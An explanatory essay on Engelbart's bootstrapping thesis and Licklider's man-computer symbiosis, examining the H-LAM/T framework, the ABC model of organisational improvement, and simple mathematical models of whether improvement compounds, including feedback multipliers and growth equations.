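# Engelbart's bootstrapping thesis and tools for thought: whether aids to human intellect compound

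## What did Licklider and Engelbart promise?

Engelbart's bootstrapping thesis is that people can repeatedly raise human intellectual effectiveness by building tools for thinking and using them to build better ones. Douglas Engelbart (1925–2013) was an American engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, best known for the computer mouse. Engelbart (1962) made the case in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, written for the US Air Force research office that was funding the work. The thesis belongs to a wider line of work on tools for thought, which are notations, media and programs that extend what their users can think rather than only speed up a task. Arabic numerals are an old example, since they let ordinary people do calculations on paper that are very awkward in Roman numerals.

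In 1962 most computers were room-sized machines that took a fully specified problem and printed an answer hours or days later. The idea that one person could think at a screen with a computer's help was unusual, but Engelbart did not invent it, and he credited the people whose ideas he used.

### The memex and the intelligence amplifier

The earliest of them was Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the American government's wartime research. In *As We May Think*, Bush (1945) complained that scientists were publishing far more than anyone could use. He pointed out that Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity had gone unnoticed for a generation because his paper did not reach the few readers able to build on it. Bush put much of the blame on indexing. A library files each item in one place, under one heading, so a reader who has found it must back out and start again to find the next. Human memory,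 by contrast, jumps from one thing to another by association.

Bush's remedy was an imaginary desk, the memex, which would hold a person's books, letters and notes on microfilm. The reader would bring up two items side by side and tap a key to join them permanently. Bush called a chain of these links a "trail". In his example, a reader who wants to know why the short Turkish bow outdid the English longbow in the Crusades links an encyclopedia article to a passage in a history, branches off into textbooks on elasticity, and inserts a page of his own analysis. Years later he can call up the trail in conversation and give a friend a copy to add to the friend's memex. Bush thought machines could take over repetitive thought, but "for mature thought there is no mechanical substitute."

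Engelbart reprinted Bush's memex passage at length. He observed that a determined person could have done the same thing with ordinary photographic equipment and filing cabinets, but would have spent so long handling the material that memory and patience gave out first. The speed of Bush's scheme therefore made a different way of working practical, as well as saving time. Much of Engelbart's own case rests on this point.

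Engelbart took the phrase "intelligence amplifier" from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things). Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* defines the term as a process that raises the power to select well above the intelligence of whoever controls the process. For example, a chess program can play no better than its programmer if the programmer simply lists the good moves. If the program instead works out more alternatives and records which ones succeeded, it may soon choose better moves than the programmer could.

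Engelbart's colleagues joked that they were after an intelligence amplifier. He rejected the phrase at first because he didn't plan to make people cleverer. He later accepted it on the understanding that the amplified intelligence belongs to what he called the H-LAM/T system, which is a person together with the language, artifacts and methods in which that person has trained. Engelbart wanted the person inside the system to understand more, whereas a chess program can beat its author without teaching the author anything about chess.

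### Licklider's time log and his forecast

J. C. R. Licklider was an American psychologist who had moved into computing. Licklider (1960) took the title of *Man-Computer Symbiosis* from biology, where a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it depend on each other to survive. He wanted computers to help people formulate problems, since the machines of the day could only solve problems that someone had already formulated. He also wanted that help to come quickly enough to use in the middle of a train of thought. To show how far off that was, he imagined a commander directing a battle with the computing service then available. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 47 seconds to calculate an answer, which arrives as 20 feet of printed numbers.

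Licklider's evidence that such help would matter was a log of his own working time. He could find no time-and-motion study of scientific thinking, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he counted as work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on "getting into a position to think". He spent hours plotting graphs, and the relations were obvious as soon as he had plotted them. Once he needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against noise, but no two experimenters had measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He spent several hours calculating comparable figures, after which he found the answer in a few seconds.

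The log is thin evidence, because Licklider observed only himself and cut back his plan for detailed records when record-keeping became the main thing he did. He hoped he was untypical but feared he was not. Still, the figure is useful for a rough calculation. If a machine did all of the preparation instantly, the same thinking would fit into 15 per cent of the hours, a speed-up of 1/0.15, or a little under seven times. If it removed only half of the preparation, the speed-up would be about 1.7. The log gives no reason to think the remaining 15 per cent would go any faster, so the gain from clerical relief is limited.

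Licklider also noticed that he had chosen problems based more on whether the clerical work was feasible than on whether he was intellectually capable of solving them. Someone freed from that clerical work might take on different and harder problems, and a count of hours saved would not measure that change.

The division of labour he proposed follows from the log. People would set the goals, at least in the early years, form hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle the rare situations that the programs did not cover. Computers would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do other routine work that fills the time between decisions. They would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but Licklider gave them "a clearly secondary status" in those areas.

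Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a review of research on how people and AI systems work together, traces a long-running dispute back to Licklider's paper and Engelbart's report. On Tong's reading, Licklider saw the computer as a colleague and Engelbart saw it as a tool. The texts partly support this reading. Licklider wanted people to think with a computer as they would with a colleague whose skills complement their own, and Engelbart treated the computer as one component of a system built around a person. But Tong also describes Licklider's partnership as co-equal, which is hard to reconcile with how Licklider divided the work. Engelbart called his imagined computer a "clerk" and credited Licklider with the clearest general case for using modern computers in this way. In the early 1960s the two men agreed about most of what the machine should do.

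They differed more over how long the partnership between people and computers would last. Licklider thought it entirely possible that machines would one day outdo the human brain at most of what people then considered exclusively human. He conceded that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future, partly to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned this left five years to develop symbiosis and 15 years to use it, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". He expected those years to be the most creative in human history.

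Licklider's range of 10 to 500 years is so wide that hardly any outcome could refute it, but it does commit him to a sequence in which people and machines work together before machines outthink people. Engelbart set no such limit, and expected the improvements to continue until every contributing discipline, from engineering and mathematics to the social sciences, had stopped advancing.

### How much Engelbart promised

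By augmenting human intellect Engelbart meant "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation", to gain the comprehension he needs, and to derive solutions. He then listed what would count as an increase:

- faster comprehension;
- better comprehension;
- a useful degree of comprehension where the situation had been too complex for any;
- faster solutions;
- better solutions;
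- solutions to problems that had seemed insoluble.

*A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), the version he published as a book chapter the next year, keeps all six with small changes of wording. In both versions he had in mind a whole way of working rather than isolated clever tricks. It was meant for diplomats and lawyers as much as for scientists, and for problems that might last twenty minutes or twenty years.

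Three of the six items on Engelbart's list concern comprehension, which he did not define closely. A workable definition is a person's own grasp of why something is so, which they can show by explaining it, applying it to new cases and spotting errors. Engelbart asked only for a "mixture" of the six items. On a literal reading, a tool could count as a success if it produced quick solutions but left its user understanding no more than before.

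Engelbart's illustrations suggest that he wanted more than this. One describes an architect at a screen about three feet across, designing a building for a steep hillside. The computer draws the site from any angle and redraws it as the design changes. It also works out that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Meanwhile, the architect keeps lists of specifications and considerations, which grow into a linked record of the thinking behind the design. The record lets the architect know why the building has its shape, and another architect or the client can later explore and annotate it.

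Engelbart wrote that he saw no particular reason not to expect gains in intellectual effectiveness comparable to those in personal travel "since horseback and sailboat days", but he attached no number. A trotting horse covers perhaps 13 kilometres in an hour and a jet airliner of 1962 covered about 900, a ratio of around seventy. Other journeys would give other ratios, and nobody has an agreed unit for intellectual effectiveness, so the comparison indicates little more than an order of magnitude. Engelbart's wording is also guarded, since seeing no reason against a large gain is weaker than having evidence for one. The introduction to the 1963 version leaves out the travel comparison.

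Engelbart thought it unlikely that native intelligence limited people's intellectual effectiveness, which fits Licklider's experience with his graphs. If the limit lies in tools and methods, people can raise it. Engelbart and his colleagues also ran one small experiment with a worse tool. They tied a pencil to a brick and compared writing with it to ordinary handwriting and typing. The brick made writing slower and less precise, hurried writing came out larger, and writing a passage twice tired the hand. Engelbart argued that a civilisation with only such pencils would have kept fewer records, calculated less and developed different concepts. The experiment supports the claim that a bad tool makes writing laborious. The claim that this would lead to different concepts is conjecture, as is the assumption that a tool much better than a pencil would help as much as the brick hurt.

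### Two distinctions

Augmentation means increasing a person's ability to understand and solve problems by redesigning their tools, language, methods and training. Automation means having a machine do a task in place of a person. A standing order that pays the rent each month is automation, because the tenant no longer has to think about it. A spreadsheet that shows a household where its money goes is augmentation, provided someone reads it and understands the household's finances better as a result.

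Engelbart's daughter Christina, in *On Bootstrapping Our Collective IQ*, describes his aim as being to "augment rather than automate the knowledge worker". This is a fair description of his purpose but a slightly too simple one of his method, which involved a lot of automation. *Augmenting Human Intellect* refers to automating the handling of symbols. A later paper from his laboratory, *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop* (1973), discusses "workshop automation" as a possible name for the whole enterprise, before stressing how much conventions, methods and roles matter alongside the tools. Both Engelbart and Licklider meant to automate the small clerical steps so that a person could do the larger task better. Whether a tool augments its user therefore depends on how it affects the person's grasp of the larger task. Licklider made a related point when he declined to call the big military control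 systems of the 1950s symbiotic, since their remaining operators mostly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate.

The other distinction is between constant-factor and compounding gains. A constant-factor gain multiplies performance once. Someone who moves house may halve their journey to work, but the shorter journey doesn't help them halve it again. A compounding gain makes the next improvement larger or quicker. A child who reads well enough to enjoy a book learns new words from it, which make the next book easier.

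A team that becomes 20 per cent more effective once stays at 1.2 times its old level. If it can use each gain to produce another 20 per cent gain, it reaches about 6 times that level after ten rounds and about 80 times after 24. Licklider's log implies a fixed gain of at most just under seven times, well short of anything like the change from horses to jets. For a change that large, Engelbart needed the thinking itself to keep improving.

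Engelbart wrote that most people who considered computers as an aid to thought pictured only a "one-pass improvement", and he found that picture barren. He proposed a loop instead. Better ways of handling symbols let a person form better concepts, and those concepts help the person devise and carry out still more powerful ways of handling symbols, which would have been too complex to organise the first time round. He therefore advised researchers to go for the quickest gains first and use them in pursuing the next, a strategy later known as bootstrapping.

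The argument gives a reason to think that such a loop exists, but Engelbart didn't estimate how much each round of improvement would add to the next. If each round adds very little, the gains soon fade. Only observation could settle how much it adds, and in 1962 there was nothing to observe because nobody had yet built the system and worked with it. Did people's gains in understanding compound once they had such tools?

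## How does Engelbart's model of the augmented human work?

Engelbart expected gains to continue because of how he thought people work. He observed that people rarely tackle a complex problem with their unaided abilities. Someone who grew up without cars has the same eyes, hands and brain as a city driver but cannot drive through traffic. A training programme could teach them, if each step built on the last. He thought the mind always moves in small steps like these, and that a culture gives people ways to break a large problem into manageable steps.

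### The parts of the system

Engelbart sorted what the culture provides into four "augmentation means":

- artifacts, which are physical objects such as chairs, hammers and pencils;
- language, which covers the concepts a person uses to divide up the world and the symbols for them, including diagrams and tables as well as words;
- methodology, which is the set of procedures and strategies a person uses to organise work towards a goal;
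- training, which brings a person's skill with the other three up to a usable standard.

H-LAM/T stands for a human together with language, artifacts, methodology and training. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, the ledger is an artifact, "debit" and "credit" are part of the language, and recording every transaction twice is part of the methodology. None of these is much use to someone without the training. If a computer replaces the ledger, the bookkeeper may have to change the language, methodology and training as well to get the benefit.

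Sitaker (2018), in *Commentaries on reading Engelbart's "Augmenting Human Intellect"*, complains that Engelbart called training necessary but never discussed whether an employer, the learner or a government would provide it. The complaint is fair, since a system that takes a long time to learn will spread only if somebody pays for the training.

Engelbart later regrouped the same ingredients into two systems. *The Augmentation System Framework* (Engelbart and Hooper, 1988) describes a tool system and a human system, which consists of natural abilities, training, and social and cultural practices. Engelbart recalled deciding that the computer was "just another category of tool", but an unusually disruptive one. He had worked on the scaling of physical devices and knew that a large enough change in quantity becomes a change in kind. For example, an aircraft design that flies at one size may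 not fly at another.

The capabilities of an H-LAM/T system form a hierarchy, in which higher capabilities consist of lower ones. Muscle movements make up a pencil stroke, strokes make up a letter, and letters make up a memo. Writing the memo may be one step in organising a committee or changing a policy. Engelbart also sorted processes by whether a person, an artifact or both carry them out. A person can plan a two-line memo entirely in their head, while a typewriter prints a character by itself once someone strikes the key. Most office work combines human and artifact processes into what he called composite processes.

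Engelbart's worked example is writing an important memo, which involves planning, developing the subject matter, composing the text, producing the copy and distributing it. If the memo is only a paragraph long, the writer can plan, develop and compose it mentally, and needs artifacts only to produce and distribute it. For a long memo, the writer uses pencil and paper at every step, revising plans and working through successive drafts. The writer also has to decide which step to take next and when, which Engelbart called the executive capability. It draws on habit, prejudice and intuition as well as deliberate method.

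Executive work is trivial when someone answers a telephone, but it grows quickly with the size of the task. Engelbart imagined a person telephoning to arrange a committee meeting, which would settle a budget policy needed to estimate staffing. He compared this to a chain of contractors who each plan, write specifications and subcontract, until somebody at the bottom does the production work. In the H-LAM/T system, one person fills every position in the chain. Supervising takes effort away from production, and whenever new understanding changes the plan, every contractor has to revise the specifications. Hardly anyone has been trained in most of these roles, so Engelbart expected significant gains even from a computer that helped only with the executive work.

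The person and the artifacts meet at the "man-artifact interface", which Engelbart considered centuries old. When someone types, a finger strikes a key and the key moves a linkage. These movements matter only because they connect the mental process that chose the word to the mechanical process that prints it. A clumsy connection can waste the abilities of both the person and the machine.

### The writing machine

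To show how a change in one part affects the rest, Engelbart asked readers to imagine a high-speed electric typewriter that prints a hidden code in its ink and the shapes of its characters. When the writer runs a wired stylus along a printed line, the stylus reads the code and the machine types the same words again. The writer can sweep over the line faster than the machine types, because the machine stores the words and catches up while the writer decides what to copy next. Readers today would call this copy and paste. In 1962, a typist who wanted to move a paragraph had to retype it or cut up the page.

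The machine directly improves one low-level ability, reproducing existing text. This changes drafting, because the writer can write down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later, or build a trial draft from pieces of old ones. It also changes filing, because once any part of a working record is easy to update, it becomes practical to keep special files that current work both draws on and adds to. With those files, the writer can plan and follow procedures that were previously too much trouble.

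People skip a useful practice when it takes more effort than it is worth, so making one small step easier can make a whole practice feasible. Improvements keep leading to further ones only while each saves enough effort to make another practice worthwhile. Engelbart did not estimate how much mental effort the new procedures would demand.

Changes also travel down the hierarchy. A new high-level ability can give people a reason to do something they could always do but had no use for. Engelbart gave no example at this point, but his writing machine suggests one. Any typist could have put a short subject code at the head of each paragraph, but the codes would have been pointless in a one-off letter. They become useful once a writer keeps a large file of reusable passages and needs to find the right one.

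Engelbart wrote that quick duplication and rearrangement of text could produce "total changes" in a person's hierarchy and greatly increase their overall effectiveness. Sitaker, who had a text editor considerably more fluid than the stylus, reported a more mixed result 56 years later. An eight-line program took four minutes to check one of Engelbart's figures, on how many common words make up half of ordinary English text. But Sitaker still worked out most new ideas with typed notes, pencil and paper, much as someone would have done in 1962, although revision was easier and reference works were quicker to reach. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that a tool can transform the lower levels of the hierarchy while the upper levels stay recognisable.

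Engelbart had a possible explanation for such a result. He expected commercial equipment to arrive slowly and in small changes, and people to adjust their habits a little at a time. He wanted a research effort to explore changes in artifacts, language and methods together, which he thought would be much faster. But Engelbart and Hooper describe designing a whole augmentation system as hopeless, and recommend steering how people and tools evolve together.

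### Symbols, language and the brick

Text is only one kind of symbol. To argue that better handling of symbols in general would improve thinking, Engelbart described four stages in the growth of human intellectual ability:

1. Concept manipulation is thinking without words or signs. Someone letting a door swing shut pictures the person behind them, who is carrying hot coffee and sticky pastries, and throws back an arm to stop the door.
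2. Symbol manipulation uses a mental symbol in place of the concept. A shepherd with 27 sheep can remember the number and count, instead of remembering what each sheep looks like.
3. Manual external symbol manipulation puts the symbols on sand or paper, where they support memory and help people visualise.
4. Automated external symbol manipulation gives a computer the job of arranging, storing, recalling and transforming the symbols on a display, very quickly and with little instruction from the person.

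Engelbart called this a historical progression in 1962, but in the 1963 version he described it as "not necessarily historical". The later description suits the argument, which offers no dates or archaeological evidence.

Besides rearranging text, a computer could collect every statement that bears on one consideration, or replace specialist terms with the reader's own definitions. It could store a structure of concepts too intricate for anyone to inspect except in small pieces, and display whichever view the person needed. Engelbart wrote that the basic purpose of all this was to develop the person's "mental structure", the inner organisation that provides understanding, until the person could take the key decision. This is stricter than his definition of augmentation, under which faster solutions alone might count. He admitted that he did not know whether a mental structure grows like a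 garden, comes together through practice like a basketball team, or needs precise assembly like a machine. He expected to find out what helped it develop by trial and observation.

Engelbart based the link from symbols to thought on what he called the Neo-Whorfian hypothesis. Benjamin Lee Whorf, an American linguist, had argued that the structure of a language limits its speakers' view of the world. Engelbart extended the idea to tools, proposing that the means by which people handle symbols outside their heads directly affect how their language and their capacity for effective intellectual work evolve. If Whorf was also right, tools would affect thought both directly and through language.

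Engelbart acknowledged the objection that people who often need an awkward concept will find an easier way to express it. He replied that people can still follow Shakespeare, so English must have changed far less since his time than daily life had. He therefore thought it unlikely that people had inherited the best possible language for solving problems. The example shows that English changes slowly, but it is weak evidence that this holds anyone back, because mathematicians and chemists have developed their own notations without waiting for English to change.

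Most linguists and psychologists now reject the strong claim that a language determines what its speakers can think, but many accept that it has smaller effects on memory, attention and judgement. For example, speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language without words for exact numbers, can usually match the number of objects in front of them but make more mistakes when they have to remember it. This fits Engelbart's example of the shepherd quite well, although researchers still disagree about how far such effects extend.

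Engelbart's own evidence for the part about tools was the pencil tied to a brick. He had looked for a simple improvement in symbol handling whose effects he could imagine, and found it easier to make the handling worse. Engelbart timed the writing of one seven-word sentence, "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization":

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Typewriter | 7 seconds |
| Ordinary handwriting | 20 seconds |
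| Brick pencil | 65 seconds |
| Brick pencil, writing large | 42 seconds |

The brick made handwriting more than three times slower, and writing large recovered about a third of the time. Engelbart gave a single time for each method and did not state how many people took part, but the effect is large and unsurprising. Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext", presents the brick in *Computer Lib/Dream Machines* (1974) as Engelbart's way of explaining augmentation to people outside his institute.

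The claim about thought remains conjecture, because the writer only had to copy out a sentence and had no problem to solve. The times measure how quickly a person can put words on paper, and the writer had not practised with the brick. People who had only brick pencils would build up the muscles to use them, memorise more and talk more. Engelbart also expected them to develop symbols that took less movement to write, which would reduce the handicap. Times from a first attempt do not show how much of the handicap would remain after generations of adjustment.

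The typewriter is a better comparison. Typing was nearly three times faster than handwriting, so it sped writing up by about as much as the brick slowed it down, and by 1962 people had been typing for decades. Evidence that typists reasoned differently from people who wrote by hand would have supported the hypothesis far better than the brick did. Engelbart claimed only "a little intuitive substantiation" from the brick, which is about as much as it provides.

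Long division gave Engelbart a stronger argument. He pointed out that someone who had never used written symbols could not have predicted it. The procedure needs somewhere to put the intermediate figures, so at least some methods of thinking exist only because a suitable medium does. This supports a modest form of the hypothesis, but it doesn't show how many more such methods computers could make possible.

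Engelbart also imagined a cheap pocket device that could find any dictionary definition in under three seconds, and asked how it would affect vocabulary, education and people's willingness to explore unfamiliar fields. He used this device in place of the brick when he presented the hypothesis in 1963. Smartphones now do this, but they have changed so much else that the effect of quick definitions is hard to isolate.

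### Organisation and native intelligence

Engelbart considered where the extra intelligence would be if better tools and methods made someone more intelligent in practice. He began by analyzing, level by level, a computer that performs an impressive task. A programmer can break the task into statements in a programming language, then into smaller functions, then into basic machine commands. A machine designer can show how memory registers and adders carry out those commands, a logic designer how simple circuits make up the registers and adders, and a circuit engineer how transistors and resistors make up the circuits. No single part at any of these levels could be called the intelligent one.

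Engelbart concluded that intelligence depends on organisation. He borrowed the word "synergism" from biology, where it means that parts acting together have a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects. He thought human intelligence arose from nerve cells in this way, and that tools, language and methods added further levels on top. In that sense, he wrote, people had been developing "artificial intelligence" for centuries.

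This explains why reorganising a system could make it more capable, but it doesn't help much in choosing how to reorganise it. Many arrangements produce less than the sum of their parts. Engelbart accepted that no existing theory could evaluate the performance of a whole H-LAM/T system, and that improving one would take experiments.

The emphasis on organisation also explains why Engelbart doubted that native intelligence was holding people back. He held that people are biologically at the same stage as those who thought without symbols. If so, everything that separates long division from remembering individual sheep comes from the augmentation means. Those means had evolved across large populations with little design, nobody had fitted them to individuals, and people picked up most of their executive skills by trial and imitation. This suggests there was a lot of room for improvement with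 the same brains, though native ability may still matter once everyone has the same tools.

Engelbart expected memory, intelligence and pattern perception to have a "highly compounded" effect on the result of any large task, because such a task involves many levels of the hierarchy. For example, if a task involves five levels, a better memory makes a person 10 per cent more effective at each, and the effects multiply, then the person is 1.1 to the fifth power, or about 1.61, times as effective overall. Engelbart expected computers to have the same kind of effect once they could help at every level, not only with clerical work at the bottom. Irrational habits of mind could also affect every level, and he accepted that early research might have to work around them.

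"Compounded" here means only that an improvement multiplies through the levels of one task. The gain is still a constant factor unless somebody uses the improved system to improve it further.

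## When does improving the means of improvement compound?

In the last part of *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart proposes a research programme whose researchers are the first users of what they build, so that each tool helps them build the next.

### The regenerative feature

Engelbart recommended augmenting computer programmers first, and gave nine reasons. Some were about making the experiments easier. A programmer can tackle a large, realistic problem alone and with little reference material, and a program has an unambiguous form that a computer can search and rearrange. Programmers are also easier to compare than diplomats or designers, because anyone can check whether a program works. They already used computers and formal methods, so the new equipment would seem less strange to them than to most people. The ninth reason was that augmentation research needs a lot of programming,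 so making programmers more effective would speed up the research.

Engelbart called this the "basic regenerative feature" of the plan. Electrical engineers use "regenerative" for positive feedback, in which part of an amplifier's output returns to its input. The researchers were developing tools for people with complex intellectual problems, and they had such problems themselves.

He arranged the work in four activities:

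- A1 tests the basic idea. Four to six people develop tools for their own programming and start using them straight away.
- A2 begins once A1 has succeeded. It develops tools for augmentation researchers, including its own staff, using the best laboratory equipment.
- A3 runs alongside A2 and turns the results into practical systems, first for programmers and then for other professions.
- A4 works on getting people to accept the new techniques and apply them to society's most critical problems. Engelbart suspected that this might turn out to be the most critical problem of all.

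The A1 group would begin with simple abilities, such as composing and modifying text, and work up to programming as a whole. Engelbart suggested programs that answer questions about other programs, and descriptive labels that do nothing when a program runs but help the computer find things in it. He wanted "quick and rough scaffolding" rather than careful engineering, because early ideas might look wrong once the group had advanced, and even rough tools would help with the harder work.

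The same reasoning changed how he meant to judge the results. He had previously recommended controlled experiments on specially trained subjects, but he now thought the group needed only enough formal method to recognise an improvement and compare two competing innovations. If no gains were obvious after a year or so, it would be time to "begin incorporating more science". This is reasonable if the gains are large. But a team that improved by 5 per cent each round would take about 14 rounds to double its effectiveness, and people who had built the tools themselves could easily miss or imagine a gain that small.

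Engelbart thought A1 could probably "spiral upwards indefinitely", but he preferred to reorganise the programme once it had verified the basic idea. In the second phase the loop runs through A2, which he described as "lifting itself by the bootstraps", while A3 passes its products to the outside world. He also wanted some of the loop to reach outside users. A3's first general product, CAUG-I, would contain a basic problem-solving kit and a kit for making tools, so that users could adapt the system to their own work.

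### A, B and C activities

By the 1990s Engelbart was applying the same idea to organisations of every kind. Engelbart and Engelbart (1991), in *Bootstrapping Organizations Into the 21st Century*, divided an organisation's work into A, B and C activities. The letters have nothing to do with the A1 to A4 of 1962. In an aircraft manufacturer they might look like this:

- A is the ordinary work of designing, building and selling aircraft.
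- B is the work of improving A, for example by replacing paper change orders with a shared online record that suppliers can see at once.
- C is the work of improving B, for example by finding better ways to choose, test and introduce systems like that record.

Aircraft suit the example because so much of the work of building them is coordination. *Toward High-Performance Organizations* (Engelbart, 1992) describes a major aircraft programme with 2,000 to 3,000 people and up to 6,000 supplier companies in three tiers. A C team there would ask how large an improvement to attempt at once, how many people to include in a trial, and how much to measure before, during and after the trial. Executives who review the budget and staffing of the B work also do C work.

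The 1962 plan had much the same structure. A4 applied the tools to real problems, A3 improved the tools that A4 used, and A2 improved the tools that A3 used. Engelbart also kept the feedback, assuming that B and C could each use some of their own output. He looked for skills that all three activities need and settled on the basic skills of knowledge work, such as identifying needs, designing solutions and learning from the results. If the manufacturer's C team finds a better way to record why people made a decision, the aircraft designers, the B team and the C team itself can all use it.

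Engelbart also argued that organisations should share the cost of C. An aircraft maker and a hospital do very different A work, but both need to know how to run a trial of a new system. Sharing C work also reveals fewer secrets than sharing A work, so even rivals could cooperate on it while "competing like hell out of our front doors". Engelbart and Engelbart wrote that a good pilot environment would be very costly for one organisation to build alone. Engelbart later called groups that pool C work networked improvement communities.

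Engelbart (2003), in *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, offered two precedents. The US Department of Defense had made a relatively small investment in what became the Internet, and competing companies had shared knowledge about quality programmes and the ISO 9000 quality standards. He reported significant gains for the companies but gave no figures. The examples are good evidence that rivals will pay for common foundations, but they don't establish that the participants improved at an accelerating rate. If C results are as generic as Engelbart thought, sharing also means that a company may prefer to wait and copy them after others have paid.

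The Doug Engelbart Institute, which promotes Engelbart's work, makes the boldest claim in *The ABCs of Organizational Improvement*, where it describes C as the point of leverage for moving from an incremental improvement curve to an "exponential improvement curve". The institute's *An ABC Model for Bootstrapping Collective IQ* compares two organisations carrying out the same project, only one of which has an active C team. That organisation gets steadily faster at improving, while the other keeps improving step by step. The comparison is a thought experiment with no data behind it, but simple mathematics can test whether the conclusion follows.

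### What curve do B and C produce?

In Engelbart's mathematical version, investing in A gives a single boost. Investing in B raises the rate at which A improves (the first derivative), and investing in C raises the rate at which that rate increases (the second derivative). He called the effects of B and C "single and double compounding, if you wish".

Suppose the aircraft manufacturer scores 100 on some measure of performance. B adds 5 points a year, and C raises that yearly amount by 1 point each year. If A0 is the starting score, b is the initial yearly gain, c is the yearly increase in b, and t is the number of years, then

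A(t) = A0 + b·t + c·t²/2

After ten years the score is 100 + 50 + 50 = 200. Without C it would be 150. The curve is quadratic rather than exponential. An exponential curve would grow by the same percentage every year, but this one grows at 5 per cent a year at the start, 7.5 per cent after ten years, 5 per cent after 30 and about 2 per cent after 100.

Adding a fourth activity to improve C would produce a term in t³, and a fifth would produce one in t⁴. As long as the top activity contributes a constant amount, no finite number of activities produces exponential growth. Pooling C work with other companies could make c larger, but the curve would still be quadratic.

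The result changes if B adds a percentage of the current score instead of a fixed number of points. With continuous growth at 5 per cent a year, the score reaches about 165 after ten years. This is already exponential without any C activity. If C raises the growth rate steadily by one percentage point a year, the score is

A(t) = 100 × e^(0.05t + 0.005t²)

or about 272 after ten years. This is faster than exponential growth, because the percentage itself keeps rising. It does not shoot up to infinity at some date, however. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper on AI that helps to improve AI, makes the same point about a quantity that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after.

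Engelbart's feedback paths offer another route to exponential growth. Suppose that, in the version with fixed points, C uses its own results to become 10 per cent more productive each year. The manufacturer scores about 222 after ten years, compared with 200 when C is constant, and about 1,860 after 30 years, compared with 700. The feedback eventually makes a very large difference, but its effect would be hard to detect in a ten-year trial.

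Exponential growth requires each round of improvement to add an amount proportional to what is already there. A closed loop does not guarantee this, because it may add the same fixed amount each round, which makes growth linear. Engelbart gave good reasons to expect some feedback, but I find no argument in the ABC model that it would be proportional.

The shape of the curve also depends on the unit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess programs, whose progress is roughly linear in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Calling an organisation's improvement exponential therefore means little without saying what is measured.

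### The feedback multiplier

Another way to test the claim is to follow a single improvement and count how much further improvement it causes. Call this number k, the feedback multiplier. If one unit of improvement leads to k more units, those lead to k² more, and so on. When k is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1−k)

Suppose a programming team builds a tool that saves an hour a week, and uses that hour to build more tools. If each hour saved leads to another k hours of savings, the team ends up saving 1.25 hours a week when k is 0.2, and ten when k is 0.9. The savings level off in both cases, but when k is 0.9 they grow for many rounds first.

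| k | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | None |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | None |

When k is exactly 1, every round adds the same amount and the total rises in a straight line. Exponential growth needs k to stay above 1 by a fixed margin. A team that becomes 20 per cent more effective in every round has a k of 1.2, because each gain is 1.2 times the one before. In the quadratic example, the manufacturer's yearly gains are 5.5 points, then 6.5, then 7.5, so the ratio between successive gains falls from about 1.18 towards 1.

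The symbol k comes from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008), written during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson about self-improving AI, illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. As the team pulled out a control rod in stages, the radiation rose and levelled off each time. After the last stage k was 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

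With k at 0.9994, each starting neutron would have led to a total of about 1,667, and the reaction would have levelled off. With k little more than a tenth of a per cent higher, growth has no built-in limit. If k for a research group were close to 1, nobody could measure it precisely enough to tell which outcome to expect.

Yudkowsky called the analogy between a nuclear chain reaction and self-improvement inexact. Discoveries, unlike neutrons, differ from one another and have no common unit. A programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, and nobody can repeat Newton's steps to get a calculus twice as powerful. For a research group, k is at best an average over many dissimilar improvements.

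The value of k can also change. Suppose it starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.1 each round as the team uses up the easy improvements. The gains grow at first and then shrink, and the total comes to about 8.4 times the first improvement. During the early rounds, the team would have good reason to think it had found a compounding process.

### Growth when ideas get harder to find

A growth equation can express the same question continuously. Let Q be how effective a group's tools make it at developing better tools, and let φ be a number that describes how strongly the current level affects further progress:

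dQ/dt = Q^φ

The left side is the speed at which Q improves. If Q starts at 1 and time is in arbitrary units, the results are:

| φ | Q at time t | Q at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | 11 |
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | 36 |
| 1 | e^t | about 22,000 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | Already infinite at t = 1 |

When φ is below 1, better tools may still speed up progress, but the percentage growth rate falls as Q rises. Growth is exponential only when φ is exactly 1. When φ is above 1, the equation predicts that Q will reach infinity in a finite time, so something the equation leaves out must limit growth before then.

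There are good reasons to expect φ to be below 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adapts a growth model from the economist Charles Jones that includes two of them. Later ideas tend to be harder to find, and doubling the amount of research labour less than doubles progress because people duplicate each other's work. The model is

dQ/dt = δ·L^λ·Q^(1−β)

where L is research labour, δ is its productivity, λ measures how well extra labour adds up (1 means no duplication), and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed amount of labour, φ is 1 − β, and growth is slower than exponential whenever β is above zero.

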